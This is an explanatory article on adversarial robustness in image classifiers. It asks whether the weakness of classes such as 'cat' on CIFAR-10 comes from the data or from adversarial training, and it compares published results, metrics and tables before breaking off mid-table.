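# Does uneven robustness across classes come from the dataset or from the training method?

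## What does it mean for one class to be less robust than another?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks. Training sets their parameters, which are millions of adjustable numbers, using labelled examples. Small changes to a picture's pixels can easily make these networks misclassify it. A change chosen to do this, within a size limit, is called an adversarial perturbation, and people usually can't see it. The most widely used defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed pictures, whereas standard training uses only unperturbed ones.

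Adversarial training protects some classes far better than others. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and then attacked it. The network recognised 67% of the automobiles but only 17% of the cats, although the training set held equal numbers of each. Xu and colleagues attribute the disparity to adversarial training. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) found that "cat" was the weakest class in 13 of 17 robust CIFAR-10 models and concluded nearly the opposite, that vulnerability looks like "an intrinsic data property rather than a training artifact". Both explanations could be right, but showing how requires some definitions.

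### Clean and robust accuracy

An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace it with an image of another class, so every definition of robustness sets a perturbation radius, ε, the largest change the attacker may make. On CIFAR-10, ε is usually 8/255, which means the attacker may raise or lower each colour value, on its scale of 0 to 255, by at most 8, or about 3% of the range. This limit on each value separately is called an ℓ∞ limit. The main alternative, ℓ2, limits the Euclidean length of the change across all pixels.

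Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test pictures that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack within the perturbation radius. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, showed how the corresponding error rates fit together:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

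The robust error on the left is the probability that some allowed perturbation produces a wrong answer. The natural error is the share of pictures that the model gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes.

Within each class, too, robust error is the sum of natural error and boundary error. In the example above, the network's clean accuracy was 65% on cats and 93% on automobiles, so its natural error was 35% on cats and 7% on automobiles. Its boundary error was 48% on cats and 26% on automobiles. Of the 50-point gap in robust accuracy between the two classes, 28 points are already present on clean images, and the attack adds the other 22.

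Nobody can try every perturbation, so a reported robust accuracy is accuracy against a particular attack, and a stronger attack gives a lower number. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) measured one CIFAR-10 network at 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. Many researchers now use AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020); a picture counts as robust only if all four fail on it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that 98 CIFAR-10 models average 87.5% clean accuracy and 53.4% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at radius 8/255, and that the most robust of them reaches 93.6% and 75.3%.

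One class is less robust than another when its robust accuracy is lower under the same attack at the same radius. The class gap is the difference in clean or robust accuracy between classes. The weakest class is the one with the lowest robust accuracy.

### What adversarial training minimises

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem nested inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

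Here x is a picture, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and δ the perturbation. The loss L is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over the data, in practice the training set.

The inner maximisation is the attack, which seeks the allowed perturbation that most increases the current network's loss. Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point within the radius and calculates, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. It then moves every value a small fixed amount in that direction, brings any value outside the radius back within it, and repeats. For CIFAR-10 training, they used seven steps of size 2 with a radius of 8, on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

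The outer step, the minimisation, is ordinary training: it adjusts θ to lower the loss on the pictures from the inner step. Perturbations that worked against the old parameters may not work against the new ones, so the attack runs again on every batch. The whole procedure is usually called PGD training or Madry training.

Classes enter this formula only through the labels. If all classes have the same number of pictures, the average over pictures equals the average of the class losses, so its value doesn't change when a network's loss rises on cats and falls by the same amount on trucks.

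The other common form is TRADES, from Zhang and colleagues. In the notation of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DAFA*, it minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\big)\Big)$$

The first term is cross-entropy, the usual loss in standard training, computed on the clean picture. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, to compare the network's predictions for the clean and perturbed pictures. This second term doesn't use the label, so it is small whenever the prediction barely changes across the whole radius, even if the prediction is wrong.

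The weight β controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Setting β = 0 gives standard training. Zhang and colleagues, who write the weight as 1/λ, raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

### Measuring the gap on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes that do not overlap. Each class has 5,000 training photographs and 1,000 test photographs, according to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. Four classes are vehicles and six are animals, and networks mostly confuse classes within the same group.

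Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, proposed two measures of how unequal the classes are. Write $a_c$ for the accuracy on class c, C for the number of classes and $\bar a$ for the mean of the class accuracies. The class-wise variance (CV) and the maximum class-wise discrepancy (MCD) are

$$\mathrm{CV} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}(a_c-\bar a)^2, \qquad \mathrm{MCD} = a_{\max}-a_{\min}$$

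Among the many combinations of attack and defence that they tested is a network with Madry training under a 20-step PGD attack at ε = 0.031, which is 8/255 rounded. Its robust accuracies, from best to worst, are these:

| Class | Group | Robust accuracy (%) | Difference from mean | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | Vehicle | 71.6 | +19.4 | 376.7 |
| Truck | Vehicle | 66.8 | +14.6 | 213.5 |
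| Airplane | Vehicle | 63.8 | +11.6 | 134.8 |
| Ship | Vehicle | 63.1 | +10.9 | 119.0 |
| Horse | Animal | 59.5 | +7.3 | 53.4 |
| Frog | Animal | 57.4 | +5.2 | 27.1 |
| Bird | Animal | 39.1 | −13.1 | 171.3 |
| Dog | Animal | 38.6 | −13.6 | 184.7 |
| Deer | Animal | 36.7 | −15.5 | 239.9 |
| Cat | Animal | 25.3 | −26.9 | 723.1 |

The ten accuracies add up to 521.9, so their mean is 52.2%. The squared differences from the mean add up to about 2,244, and dividing by ten gives a CV of about 224 squared percentage points. The square root of the CV is about 15, so a typical class lies about 15 points from the mean. The MCD is 71.6 − 25.3 = 46.3 points.

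Every vehicle class scores higher than every animal class. The vehicle classes average 66.3% and the animal classes 42.8%, and this difference accounts for roughly three fifths of the variance. Cats alone contribute about a third of the total variance.

The MCD depends only on the best and the worst class, so the CV can change while the MCD stays the same. If the other eight classes were all halfway between automobile and cat, the MCD would still be 46.3, but the CV would drop to 107.

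With 1,000 test pictures per class, each of these figures has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the random choice of pictures. That is tiny compared with the 46-point gap, and the cat's last place is secure for this network. But bird, dog and deer lie within 2.4 points of each other, so their order is uncertain.

### Two questions about the gap, and two parts of training

The class ranking, meaning the order of the classes from most to least robust, is separate from the size of the class gap, and the two may have different causes. If the figures for cat and automobile in the table were swapped, the automobile would become the weakest class, but the CV and the MCD would stay the same. If instead every class's distance from the mean were halved, the cat would still be last, but the MCD would fall to 23 and the CV to 56.

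The two opening positions therefore need not conflict, because the dataset could determine which class is least robust while the training method determines how large the gap is. Shah and colleagues find that "cat" keeps coming last, which is evidence about the ranking. They score models by a certified lower bound on the ℓ2 perturbation needed to change an answer, not by accuracy under attack, so their numbers are not comparable with those in the table. Xu and colleagues are mainly concerned with the size of the gap, which they argue is slight after standard training but severe after adversarial training.

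"Training method" also covers two things, the training objective and the optimiser. The objective is the quantity that training minimises, such as the min-max formula or the TRADES loss. The optimiser is the procedure that minimises it, such as stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes small steps downhill on the loss of a few examples at a time, or Adam, a popular alternative. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) lists "standard training vs. adversarial training" and "SGD vs. ADAM" side by side as optimisation factors, but only the first comparison changes the objective. A null result from replacing SGD with Adam is therefore not evidence of what a different objective would do.

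The optimiser can also affect robustness. When a linear network has more parameters than it needs to fit the data, many parameter settings fit the training set perfectly, and the optimiser determines which one training reaches. Faghri, Gowal, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, showed that the choice of optimiser alone can make such a network more or less robust, even without adversarial training.

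### Two tests

Nearly all experiments on this subject take one of two forms. In one, the researcher holds the data fixed and varies the training. Benz and colleagues reason that if the same classes stay weak across networks or optimisers, the discrepancy has little to do with whatever changed. This inference is sound, but it covers only what was varied. Seventeen robust models might all be weak on cats because of the photographs, or because of something their training procedures share, such as minimising an average loss.

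The other form holds the training fixed and varies the data. Lee and colleagues trained one network on cats and four other animal classes, and another on the same cat pictures and four vehicle classes. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy of any class in the first network and the highest in the second. Varying the data can change more than intended. Removing classes from a dataset, for example, makes the whole task easier because there are fewer wrong answers to give. Lee and colleagues avoided this by comparing two tasks with five classes each.

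A positive result in a test of one explanation does not count against the other. If the gap depends on both similar classes and a demanding training objective, removing either will shrink it. There may then be no correct way to divide the gap between them, just as there is no correct way to say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

### What equal class sizes rule out

The simplest way for a dataset to make a class less robust is to contain too few examples of it, and the effect is severe where class sizes differ. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2025) applied PGD training to a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class had 50 times as many images as its smallest. Robust accuracy was 29.3% overall and 1.0% on the smallest class.

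They also analysed a toy problem with two bell-shaped clouds of points, equally wide and centred at equal distances on either side of zero, where one class has r times as many examples as the other. For the classifier with the lowest possible overall robust error, the robust error on the smaller class is

$$\Phi\left(-\sqrt{n}\,(\eta-\varepsilon) + \frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt{n}\,(\eta-\varepsilon)}\right)$$

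where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, n the number of features and η the distance of each class's centre from zero along each feature, with ε smaller than η. Class size enters only through ln r. When the classes are equally large, r is 1, the logarithm is zero and the second term vanishes.

CIFAR-10's classes are also equal in size, so scarcity cannot explain why models do worse on its cats than on its automobiles. But equal sizes produce equal errors in the toy problem only because the two clouds are otherwise mirror images, and real classes are not. One class may be more varied than another, as cats plausibly are because they appear in every pose and setting. It may lie closer to its neighbours, a property known as class similarity. In CIFAR-10, an animal class shares its group with five others, and a vehicle class with only three. A class may also contain more pictures that are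 individually hard to learn, a property known as sample difficulty.

Differences in class size don't fully explain uneven robustness. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TAET*, trained on unbalanced data in which classes 7, 8 and 9 were the small ones, and found that class 3 (cat in CIFAR-10) was also weak despite having more examples. Large gaps between classes of equal size also appear outside robustness research. Kaushik, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Balanced Data, Imbalanced Spectra*, studied these gaps in 11 pretrained image encoders and proposed that one source is differences in how each class's features spread across the directions of the network's internal space.

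## How much of the gap appears only with adversarial training?

Researchers disagree about whether a class gap exists without adversarial training. Xu and colleagues write that, on clean test images, the gap "does not exist in naturally trained models". Benz and colleagues write that it "also exists for normally trained models" and that adversarial training tends to increase it. "Naturally trained" and "normally trained" both refer to standard training, and both groups trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10, so a difference in data can't explain the disagreement.

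Adversarial training creates the gap if the first claim is right, and enlarges an existing difference between the classes if the second is right.

### Clean error before and after

Xu and colleagues trained the same network twice, once with standard training and once with PGD training. They compared cat and dog, the two classes with the highest clean error after standard training, with automobile and ship, the two with the lowest. Clean error is 100% minus clean accuracy. The last row averages all ten classes.

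| Class | Clean error, standard training (%) | Clean error, PGD training (%) | Rise (points) | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 23.5 | 3.1 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 16.9 | 2.7 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Automobile | 1.8 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| All ten | 5.8 | 16.2 | 10.4 | 2.8 |

Benz and colleagues are right that clean error differs between classes even before adversarial training. After standard training, the network's clean error is 9.5 points higher on cats than on automobiles. With 1,000 test pictures per class, the standard error of that difference is about 1 point, so chance can't explain it. Xu and colleagues also concede that standard models show "slight disparities".

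How much adversarial training adds to the gap depends on whether one compares the classes by their difference in accuracy or by their ratio of errors. The difference in clean accuracy between cats and automobiles triples, from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points, so two thirds of the final difference appears only with adversarial training. Cats lose more than five times as many points as automobiles do. The ratio of errors hardly changes, since the network makes 6.3 times as many errors on cats as on automobiles after standard training and 5.7 times as many after PGD training.

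Adversarial training seems to harm the weak classes most when the gap is measured in percentage points, but the error ratios suggest a more general effect. PGD training roughly triples the overall error rate, and cats still have about six times the error rate of automobiles. If so, anything else that made the task harder might have widened the gap just as much.

Xu and colleagues ask whether the wider gap is only a by-product of lower average accuracy. Their ten-class figures allow a rough check. If PGD training had multiplied every class's clean error by the average factor of 2.8, the error gap between cats and automobiles would have grown to 26.7 points, compared with the actual 28.7. The variance across classes would have grown from 7.6 to about 60 squared points, compared with the actual 85. Multiplying every class's error by the same factor would therefore produce about nine tenths of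 the growth in the gap and about two thirds of the growth in variance. The rest arises because errors grew by different factors, such as 3.6 for birds and 1.8 for ships.

This arithmetic doesn't show why the errors multiply. Xu and colleagues answer the objection with a theorem about a two-class toy problem in which the gap widens even though average accuracy barely falls.

Comparing accuracy instead of error gives a different result. The network's accuracy on cats is 90% of its accuracy on automobiles after standard training and 69% after PGD training. The relative gap in accuracy widened a good deal, while the relative gap in error, calculated from the same four numbers, narrowed slightly.

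Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison in several other settings:

- **A wider network.** With a 28-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the clean gap between cats and automobiles grew from 8.1 to 19.7 points. The ratio of errors again barely moved, from 5.3 to 5.0.
- **Other data.** SVHN is a collection of photographed house-number digits. There the clean gap between "8" and "1" grew from 3.4 to 13.6 points and the ratio of errors also rose, from 2.3 to 3.2. SVHN's classes are unequal in size, however, and "1" is the largest, so class size may contribute.
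- **Other defences.** The gap also appeared after adversarial training against ℓ2 perturbations, and with randomized smoothing, a defence that takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of a picture. The smoothed classifier did badly on cats and dogs and well on automobiles and ships.

Smoothing uses random noise and never trains on adversarial examples, so the cause of its gap between classes can't be specific to the PGD attack used in adversarial training.

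### Wide gaps without adversarial training

If the gap grows with overall error, standard training should also produce a wide gap when the task is hard. CIFAR-10 is too easy to test this well, because a standard model gets 94% of the pictures right, which leaves little room for differences between classes. Tian and colleagues measured the gap on six datasets, some of them much harder.

Their best-known figures are for CIFAR-10, where they report that adversarial training has 28 times the CV of standard training and 5 times the maximum class-wise discrepancy (MCD). These ratios are closer than they look, because variance squares the differences between classes and the square root of 28 is 5.3.

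Both ratios compare a standard model's clean accuracy with an adversarially trained model's robust accuracy, so the training and the test change together. Xu and colleagues report figures that separate the two effects. On clean images, their network's CV is 7.6 after standard training and 85 after PGD training. When the PGD-trained network is attacked, the CV is 243. Changing the training therefore raises the CV about elevenfold, and adding the attack raises it about threefold more.

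The full results from Tian and colleagues, which use the same mixed comparison, are below. For CIFAR-10, the values in their table give a variance ratio of 26, slightly below the 28 in their text.

| Dataset | MCD, standard, clean (points) | MCD, adversarial, robust (points) | CV, standard, clean | CV, adversarial, robust | CV ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.0 | 6.0 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 25 |
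| SVHN | 5.5 | 37.1 | 2.8 | 110 | 40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.8 | 52.8 | 10.8 | 284 | 26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.0 | 44.0 | 116 | 213 | 1.8 |
| STL-10 | 36.1 | 51.0 | 152 | 250 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet | 68.0 | 78.0 | 502 | 637 | 1.3 |

The large ratios all come from datasets that standard models classify almost perfectly. On the other three datasets, standard training already leaves gaps of 30 points or more.

STL-10 is the most useful comparison because it has almost the same classes as CIFAR-10, with monkeys in place of frogs, but only 500 labelled training pictures per class instead of 5,000. Standard training on STL-10 leaves a clean accuracy gap of 36 points, wider than the 29 points that PGD training leaves on CIFAR-10. The pictures also differ in size and source, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but it shows that a gap this large between everyday objects can appear without adversarial training.

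It is also easy to read too much into the low ratios at the bottom of the table. Accuracy ranges from 0% to 100%, so a gap of 68 points can't triple. Benz and colleagues also compared a standard network with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet, and they too found larger discrepancies in the adversarially trained network.

### The floor effect

So far the comparison of the two kinds of training has used clean accuracy. The same comparison doesn't work for robust accuracy, because the standard model that Xu and colleagues attacked at radius 8/255 had a robust error of 100% on every class. Its robust gap between cats and automobiles was therefore zero, compared with 48.4 points after PGD training.

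At 8/255, a standard model's robust accuracy is zero on every class, so its robust gap is zero whether or not its cats are easier to attack than its automobiles. Because of this floor effect, comparing it with an adversarially trained model can't show that adversarial training created all 48.4 points of the gap.

Xu and colleagues report that PGD training reduced robust error by 17.3 points on cats but by 65.7 on automobiles, and they infer that it helps the harder classes less. Because the standard model's robust error was 100% in every class, these reductions are the same as the PGD-trained model's robust accuracies. They can't show whether the classes were equally vulnerable in the standard model.

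One way around the floor is to ask how large a perturbation each picture can withstand. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, did this for networks with standard training. For a group P of pictures, such as a class, they define

$$\hat I_P(\tau) = \frac{\big|\{(x,y)\in P : d_\theta(x) > \tau,\ \hat y = y\}\big|}{|P|}$$

Here $d_\theta(x)$ is the distance from image x to the nearest decision boundary, and $\hat y$ is the network's prediction. The formula gives the share of the group that the network classifies correctly and that lies more than τ from the boundary. At τ = 0 this share is clean accuracy, and at τ = ε it is essentially robust accuracy at radius ε. A test at one large radius measures the share only at a large τ, where it has already fallen to zero for every class of a standard model.

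Nanda and colleagues then compare the area under a group's curve with the area for the other groups. This area equals the group's average distance to the boundary, with misclassified pictures counted as zero. They say a model has robustness bias if some group lies significantly closer to or farther from the boundary than the rest.

Nobody can calculate the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary of a deep network, so it was estimated from above and below. Two attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, search for a small perturbation that changes the answer, and its length is an upper bound on the distance. Randomized smoothing gives a lower bound. These estimates were checked on logistic regression, a simple model for which the distance can be calculated exactly. Across 151 groups from five classification tasks, each attack matched the exact calculation on whether a group was above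 or below the average in 125 cases, and smoothing matched it in 101.

Nanda and colleagues next examined five well-known convolutional networks on the same tasks, which included CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two collections of faces. In almost all cases, some groups were less robust than others. The two attacks showed the same direction of difference in 708 of 755 comparisons. Some groups, such as people aged 40 to 60 in one of the face collections, were weak in every network, while other groups were weak in some networks and strong in others. The researchers concluded that the bias depends on both the data and the learned model.

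The bias was also present early in training. After one pass through the training data, the direction measured with DeepFool matched the final one in 637 of 755 cases. However, these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, and a small network trained from scratch on the face data showed almost no bias at that stage.

This evidence is enough to reject the idea that standard models are equally vulnerable on every class, but it is weaker on how unequal the vulnerability is. Most of the reported counts give only the direction of a difference. Misclassified pictures also count as having zero distance to the boundary, so a class with low clean accuracy will look less robust even if its correctly classified pictures lie as far from the boundary as those of other classes. Nanda and colleagues didn't train the same networks adversarially, so their results can't show how much adversarial training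 changes the inequality.

### Increasing the training radius

Another way to avoid the floor is to compare weaker with stronger adversarial training, leaving out standard training. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, Ma, Wang and Liu trained networks with Madry's method at radii of 4, 8, 12 and 16/255, and attacked each at 16/255 and 20/255. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at an attack radius of 16/255. The relative spread is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

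| Training radius | Mean robust accuracy, one-step attack (%) | CV | Relative spread | Mean robust accuracy, 20-step PGD (%) | CV | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 29.0 | 190 | 0.47 | 3.5 | 10 | 0.89 |
| 8/255 | 39.0 | 234 | 0.39 | 11.2 | 50 | 0.63 |
| 12/255 | 42.0 | 312 | 0.42 | 19.4 | 98 | 0.51 |
| 16/255 | 42.9 | 352 | 0.44 | 22.5 | 128 | 0.50 |

Mean robust accuracy and its variance across classes both rise with the training radius. Ma and colleagues found the same pattern with other networks, with TRADES and on CIFAR-100, and they describe it as a trade-off between robustness and fairness.

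The floor effect is still present, however. Under PGD, the network trained at 4/255 has a mean robust accuracy of only 3.5%, so the classes can't differ much, and most of the thirteenfold rise in variance happens as accuracy rises from near zero. Relative to the mean, the spread under PGD falls from 0.89 to 0.50. Accuracy is further from zero under the one-step attack, where the variance less than doubles and the relative spread first falls and then partly recovers.

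The results for individual classes are harder to explain away. With a ResNet-50 under the one-step attack, raising the training radius from 4/255 to 16/255 changed robust accuracy as follows:

| Class | Trained at 4/255 (%) | Trained at 16/255 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 12.0 | 7.8 | −4.2 |
| Deer | 17.5 | 13.7 | −3.8 |
| Horse | 39.9 | 51.4 | +11.5 |
| Ship | 34.2 | 62.4 | +28.2 |

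Cats and deer became less robust even though the training was stronger and the average rose by 12 points. Neither a floor effect nor a uniform change in difficulty would produce this. The gap widens both in points and as a ratio. The fall for cats is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real. However, these figures come from a one-step attack, which overstates robustness, and the paper doesn't give per-class results for PGD.

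Stronger adversarial training doesn't always lower robust accuracy in the weakest class. Xu and colleagues trained two TRADES models, with weights of 1 and 6 on the robustness term, and attacked both at a radius of 8/255. With the larger weight, robust accuracy rose by 7.1 points in the weakest class and by 8.4 on average. Clean accuracy fell by 7.9 points in the weakest class and by 5.0 on average. Whether the weakest class loses robust accuracy seems to depend on how the training is strengthened, and perhaps also on the attack radius used in testing.

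### Absolute and relative gaps in recent models

The most recent comparison has the same ambiguity. In April 2026, Shah and colleagues scored 22 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, and concluded that more robust models have greater disparity between classes. None of the 22 is a standard model, so the results are evidence about whether the gap grows with robustness, but not about whether standard models already have one.

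Their score for a picture is based on confidence. It is the model's confidence in the correct class minus its confidence in the strongest rival, multiplied by about 1.25, or zero if the rival wins. Each class's score $s_i$ is the average over its pictures. Shah and colleagues measure disparity in two ways. One is the range, the best class's score minus the worst's, which they call the Robustness Disparity Index. The other is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

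$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}|s_i - s_j|}{2K^2\,\bar s}$$

where K is the number of classes and $\bar s$ the mean of their scores. The coefficient is the average difference between two classes divided by twice the mean. It is 0 when all classes score the same and approaches 1 when a single class has nearly everything.

The range and the Gini coefficient respond differently when scores rise. Suppose two classes score 0.2 and 0.4, which gives a range of 0.2 and a coefficient of 0.17. If both scores double, the range doubles and the coefficient stays the same. If both scores rise by 0.4, the range stays the same and the coefficient falls to 0.07.

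Shah and colleagues base their conclusion on the range, but their table also lists the Gini coefficients, and these tend to move the other way. Spearman's rank correlation shows this. It is +1 when two quantities put the models in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. Calculated from their table, the correlations are:

| Models | Measure of robustness | Correlation with range | Correlation with Gini coefficient |
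|---|---|---|---|
| 17 on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy | +0.60 | −0.67 |
| 17 on CIFAR-10 | Mean score | +0.90 | −0.81 |
| 5 on ImageNet | Robust accuracy | +1.00 | −1.00 |

More robust models are more unequal when measured by the range between their best and worst classes, but more equal when measured by the Gini coefficient. Two CIFAR-10 models show how this happens. The most robust model, with 82.3% robust accuracy, scores 0.616 on automobiles, its best class, and 0.283 on cats, its worst. Its range is 0.333 and its Gini coefficient is 0.135. Rice2020, a much less robust model with 67.7% robust accuracy, scores 0.231 on trucks, its best class, and 0.031 on cats, its worst. Both scores are lower than the more robust model's score on cats. Rice2020's range is only 0.200, but its Gini coefficient is 0.309 because its best class scores more than seven times as high as its worst.

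One reason to distrust the range in particular is that a model that is more confident overall will have higher scores and, other things being equal, a wider range, even if it resists no more attacks. Two other CIFAR-10 models, Gowal2020 and Augustin2020, have similar robust accuracies of 74.5% and 72.9%, but their ranges are 0.121 and 0.435. Most of that difference reflects their mean scores, 0.111 and 0.488. Another reason is that on ImageNet the worst of the 1,000 classes scores almost zero in every model, so the range nearly equals the best class's score.

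The Gini coefficient has the opposite weakness. It can fall just because the mean rises, while the difference a user would notice between cats and automobiles stays the same or grows. Someone deciding whether to rely on a classifier needs the absolute gap or the weakest class's figure. The relative gap is more useful for checking whether a change in training affects classes differently or moves them all by a similar factor. Even then, the answer depends on whether one counts errors or correct answers, as the clean errors on CIFAR-10 showed.

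In Shah and colleagues' table, the weakest class's score rises with robust accuracy (rank correlation +0.74), whereas the score for cats fell when Ma and colleagues raised the training radius. A plausible reason for the difference is that the models became more robust in different ways. Ma and colleagues changed only the radius, but the leaderboard models also differ in architecture, and several of the strongest were trained on additional real or generated pictures.

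## Do the same classes stay weak when the model or training method changes?

The weakest class hardly changes from one robust model to the next, even though the size of the class gap varies a great deal. On CIFAR-10, the weakest class is nearly always cat. Benz et al. and Shah et al. take this consistency as evidence that the cause lies in the images. The experiments behind that view vary the architecture, optimiser, defence or attack.

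### Comparing whole class profiles

Benz and colleagues compared networks by cosine similarity. Write $d_c$ for one network's accuracy on class c minus its mean accuracy over all classes, and $d'_c$ for the same quantity in a second network. Then

$$\cos(d,d') = \frac{\sum_{c} d_c\, d'_c}{\sqrt{\sum_{c} d_c^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{c} d_c'^2}}$$

The similarity is 1 when the two networks have the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses, about 0 when the patterns are unrelated, and −1 when they are opposite. The paper's captions mention only "class-wise accuracies", but the calculation must subtract the mean first. Otherwise, two MNIST networks that read about 99% of every digit correctly would have a similarity of almost exactly 1, but the reported value is 0.64. Subtracting the means makes the measure identical to Pearson's correlation coefficient.

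| What varied | Dataset | Training | Accuracy compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two architectures | MNIST | Standard | Clean | 0.64 |
| Architecture | SVHN | Standard | Clean | about 0.84 on average |
| Architecture | CIFAR-10 | Standard | Clean | above 0.93 |
| Architecture | CIFAR-100 | Standard | Clean | above 0.83 |
| Architecture | ImageNet | Standard | Clean | above 0.88 |
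| Optimiser, weight decay, learning-rate schedule | CIFAR-10 | Standard | Clean | above 0.97 |
| Architecture | ImageNet | PGD, ℓ2 radius 3 | Clean | above 0.92 |

Weight decay is a penalty on large parameters, and the learning-rate schedule sets how the optimiser's step size changes during training.

None of these figures concerns robust accuracy. The five networks in the last row were adversarially trained, but the comparison uses their accuracy on unperturbed images.

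With ten classes, the similarity between two unrelated profiles would average 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.33, so chance can't explain 0.93. The MNIST value of 0.64 is only about two standard deviations from zero. A standard model's accuracy varies so little between digits that a few pictures can reorder them. In Tian and colleagues' measurements, the standard deviation across digits was about a third of a percentage point, or roughly three pictures in a thousand.

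A high similarity can also hide large changes in a few classes. Benz and colleagues tried only two values of weight decay. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun varied it over a wide range on ImageNet in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, using standard training and 20 networks per setting. As weight decay rose, some classes gained clean accuracy and others lost it. Random cropping, which trains the network on randomly chosen parts of each picture, raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on "barn spider" from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

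These results are compatible with the high cosine similarities. Classes already differ widely in accuracy in a standard model, so if 45 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes each lost 20 points, regardless of how accurate they were before, the similarity between the old and new profiles would still be about 0.98.

### Four defences and five attacks

Tian and colleagues made the fullest comparison of robust accuracy. They trained the same wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with four defences: Madry training, TRADES, MART and hypersphere embedding (HE). MART puts extra weight on pictures the network misclassifies, and HE rescales the network's features and weights to a fixed length.

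They then attacked each network in five ways. FGSM takes one step, PGD takes twenty, and CW uses a different loss. The transfer attack computes its perturbations on a separate network with standard training. The query attack, NAttack, uses only the target network's outputs. The table gives the lowest and highest values among the four defences.

| Attack | Robust accuracy, cat (%) | Robust accuracy, automobile (%) | Gap between best and worst class (points) |
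|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 41.5–45.7 | 81.2–85.9 | 39.2–44.0 |
| CW | 37.7–44.4 | 79.5–87.5 | 41.0–47.0 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 25.3–35.4 | 71.6–80.6 | 42.6–51.1 |
| Transfer | 60.8–68.3 | 87.7–95.9 | 19.4–35.1 |
| Query | 31.4–49.0 | 77.7–88.3 | 34.4–46.3 |

In all 20 combinations, automobile was the most robust class and cat the least. A few of the margins were narrow. The CW attack used only 200 pictures per class, and in the TRADES network cat came last by one picture, with 77 correct against 78 for bird. But cat came last too consistently across the whole table for this to be chance.

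The rest of the ranking is also fairly stable. Bird, cat, deer and dog were the four weakest classes in 19 of the 20 combinations. *Generalist++* (2025) compares several other adversarial training methods, some of which defend against more than one type of perturbation. Every model had noticeably lower clean accuracy on the same four classes.

Benz and colleagues' measure, cosine similarity, gives a similar result for the robust accuracies in Tian and colleagues' table. Under PGD, the similarity between any two of the four defences is between 0.96 and 0.98.

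Under weaker attacks, the order within the weak group seems to depend on the defence. The second-weakest class was bird in nine of the ten tests of TRADES and HE, but deer or dog in all ten tests of Madry training and MART. Much of this difference disappears under a stronger attack. Ordinary PGD has trouble finding a useful direction when a network spreads its confidence almost evenly over the classes, so Tian and colleagues designed Temperature-PGD, which exaggerates the differences between the network's outputs before calculating each step. At its strongest setting against each defence, this attack leaves cat weakest and deer second weakest in all four networks, though for TRADES deer is only 1.1 points below bird.

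The stronger attack also changes which defence looks most uneven. In the next table, relative spread is again the standard deviation across classes divided by the mean.

| Defence | Mean robust accuracy, PGD (%) | Relative spread | Mean robust accuracy, Temperature-PGD (%) | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 52.1 | 0.29 | 51.8 | 0.30 |
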